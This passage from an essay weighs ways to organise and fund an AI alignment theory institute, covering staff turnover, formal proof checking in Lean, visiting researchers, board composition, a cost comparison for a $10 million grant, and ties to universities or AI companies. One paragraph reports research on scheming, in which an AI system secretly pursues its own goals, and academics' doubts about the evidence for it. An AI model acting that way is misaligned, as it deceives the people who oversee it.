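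Turnover works at Janelia because many biologists want the vacant positions, and because HHMI can keep funding some departing scientists at universities. Experienced alignment theorists are much harder to replace. Many who left would probably go to AI companies, which can pay far more than a university and may assign them to other work.

An institute would also have to decide who should leave. If theorists disagree about whether agent foundations or singular learning theory is more promising, and the directors fire those they find less convincing, the institute may soon have nobody left to point out the directors' mistakes. Ending projects and letting people move to new ones would be safer. Even that can damage trust, as Janelia's group leaders complained in 2026, so the institute should tell recruits from the beginning that it expects to change subjects often.

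### Shared technical groups

Alignment theorists need people who can run AI agents, manage large computing jobs and keep a borrowed model secure. A single theorist would struggle to do all of this, and a university department is unlikely to employ anyone to help.

Formal proof adds another job, because somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean's language before Lean can check the proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that a mistake in the translation would lead Lean to verify a theorem other than the intended one. Of the 372 results OpenAI released in October, 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. When Leech and colleagues wrote about them four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

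The risk of formalising the wrong statement is greater in alignment theory than in most of mathematics. The Unique Games Conjecture has had a fixed statement for years, and many people can tell whether a formal version is right, but a new definition of honest behaviour may be clear only to the three people who wrote it. A permanent, on-site specialist in formal proof could ask them what they mean, and could also rewrite an AI's proof so that other theorists can read it.

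Money for such work is becoming available. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million in funding and resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). An institute that wants to criticise AI companies should be careful about how much of this money it accepts.

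The technical group should stay small at first. AI may soon do much of what its staff do today, and engineers who specialise in one tool are vulnerable, as Broad's layoffs in data science showed. Security staff are probably the safest hires, because a developer will want a person to be responsible for its model.

### Semester visits

A semester visit is quicker to arrange than a joint post and needs no agreement about tenure. Visitors aren't away from their students for long, and they can go home if the subject proves unsuitable.

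Visitors may be more useful for stating problems than for solving them. After OpenAI published its refutation, theorists could simplify it without spending a semester together, because everyone in their field knew what the hypothesis meant. Alignment theorists often haven't settled their definitions, so a visitor who asks why stability has to be a property of the whole argument may need several conversations to get a satisfactory answer, and might never start them by email.

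But an institute may not want to give 30 temporary visitors access to an unreleased model. A host who understands the subject also has to spend the semester teaching them. An institute without permanent researchers would have to borrow hosts from the small group of experienced people in the field that everyone else wants to hire.

### University seats on the board

University representatives on its board could make an alignment institute less dependent on its main donor. Coefficient Giving supports both Resolution and MAISI, and a board of the funder's friends might hesitate to publish a result that undermined the funder's strategy. Professors with secure jobs elsewhere have less to lose by objecting.

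However, a university's board appointees are there to protect its interests. They may press for overhead payments, projects that their own departments favour, or slow procedures unsuited to a two-year timeline. A provost is also no better able than a philanthropist to judge a theorem in singular learning theory. An alignment institute could deal with this by copying Perimeter's advisory committee of outside scientists.

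Mathematicians recently discovered, though, that advice without power has limits. When OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board, they instead formed AGMAI, an independent, unpaid group, with OpenAI's agreement. AGMAI publishes its recommendations but has no say in any company's decisions. According to Aaronson, OpenAI released its October results on AGMAI's recommendation. But the Association for Human Mathematics, another group of mathematicians, complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's opening request that companies not test advanced problems on internal models at all.

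Broad's partners have a narrow power to block unusually large withdrawals from the endowment. A university that lends professors to an alignment institute could ask for a similar veto, for instance over changes to the terms of joint posts. General control would be hard to justify if the university supplied neither the money nor most of the people.

### What $10 million buys

Coefficient Giving's initial grant to MAISI was $10 million. The table compares three ways to spend that amount, leaving out computing.

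| Use | Assumed price | Who it supports | Research time in two years | Research time in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate awards at Arc's rate | $1 million each over five years | 10 professors and 20 junior researchers | 4 years from professors, 40 from juniors | 10 years from professors, 100 from juniors |
| Semester stays | $100,000 each for 4.5 months | 100 visits | About 38 years | About 38 years |
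| Full-time staff | $320,000 a year each | About 15 people for two years | About 31 years | About 31 years |

The affiliate figures are based on the assumptions that each professor spends a fifth of their time on alignment and that $200,000 a year pays for one postdoc and one doctoral student. The price of a semester stay, which covers part of a salary, housing and travel, is a guess. The staff price is Flatiron's from 2017, and Resolution's is probably higher. At $500,000 per person per year, the money would buy only 20 years of staff time.

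Affiliate awards provide by far the most research time because universities pay the professors and junior researchers are cheap, although the juniors may cost more than assumed. The Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) announced more than 120 early-career posts for $70 million, or up to $583,000 each. If those posts last three years, which is another guess, each costs about $194,000 a year. At that price the affiliates' money would buy about 50 years of junior research instead of 100. Most of those juniors would also be learning the subject from a professor new to it.

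The semester stays look less productive if visitors spend their first three months learning, because that would leave only 12.5 years of research across all 100 visitors. Their value depends on how much the visitors work on alignment afterwards. If ten of them spent half their time on it for the next five years, they would add 25 years of work, most of it paid for by their universities.

Staff can start immediately and work with a model that its developer won't allow outside a secure office. But if half of them would have worked on alignment elsewhere anyway, the grant adds only about 16 years of research.

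A funder who expects to have only two years should prefer staff, or visits by people who already know some alignment theory, because the affiliates would have received just $4 million by then. With five years or more, the affiliates and the returning visitors are much better value.

### Universities, independent organisations and AI companies

The best argument for university ties is that alignment researchers need critics who don't already agree with them. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. AI safety researchers responded by building their own training programmes, funders and websites. In London and the San Francisco Bay Area, many of them work together, live together and date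 one another.

That makes it easy to share ideas but also to repeat mistakes. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the older literature. Another group of academics compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They argued that a small, tight-knit group of authors who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They took the risk seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it.

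In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. A mathematician who has never heard of their work might find a mistake those colleagues missed, as the theorists at Berkeley and Texas did with the debate proof.

Peer review itself is a weaker argument for university affiliation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very long at the frontier. Overworked machine learning reviewers also increasingly delegate reviews to chatbots. Regular conversation with sceptical specialists is the most valuable thing a university can offer an alignment institute, and it doesn't require waiting for a journal.

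Independence is most valuable when researchers have bad news. An independent institute can publish evidence that a company's safety plan won't work. It can also hire someone without the right degree and abandon a project in a week. AGMAI's members evidently valued independence enough to turn down a formal role at OpenAI. But an independent institute still has donors, and in AI safety many of them know each other and the people they fund. Transformer has criticized this closeness, and its criticism is a little more convincing because it also applies to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

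AI companies can offer access to the strongest models before anyone else, which the other two can't guarantee. The model behind OpenAI's October results was closed to outsiders, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that researchers objected to this. A theorist inside the company might be able to use such a model to work on an alignment problem, test the resulting theorem's assumptions on the model, and persuade the people who train its successor to use the result. If the time left is short, those advantages could outweigh everything else. Companies have also protected basic research in the past. Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and felt fairly well insulated from its commercial side, though he thought this would be harder now.

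The main drawback of working inside a company is its control over publication. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications, and said it influenced which projects people were willing to start. Such a process might delay a theorem showing that a popular training method can't be made safe. An outside institute could avoid this by negotiating access to a company's models along with the right to publish what it finds, but no company has to agree to both.
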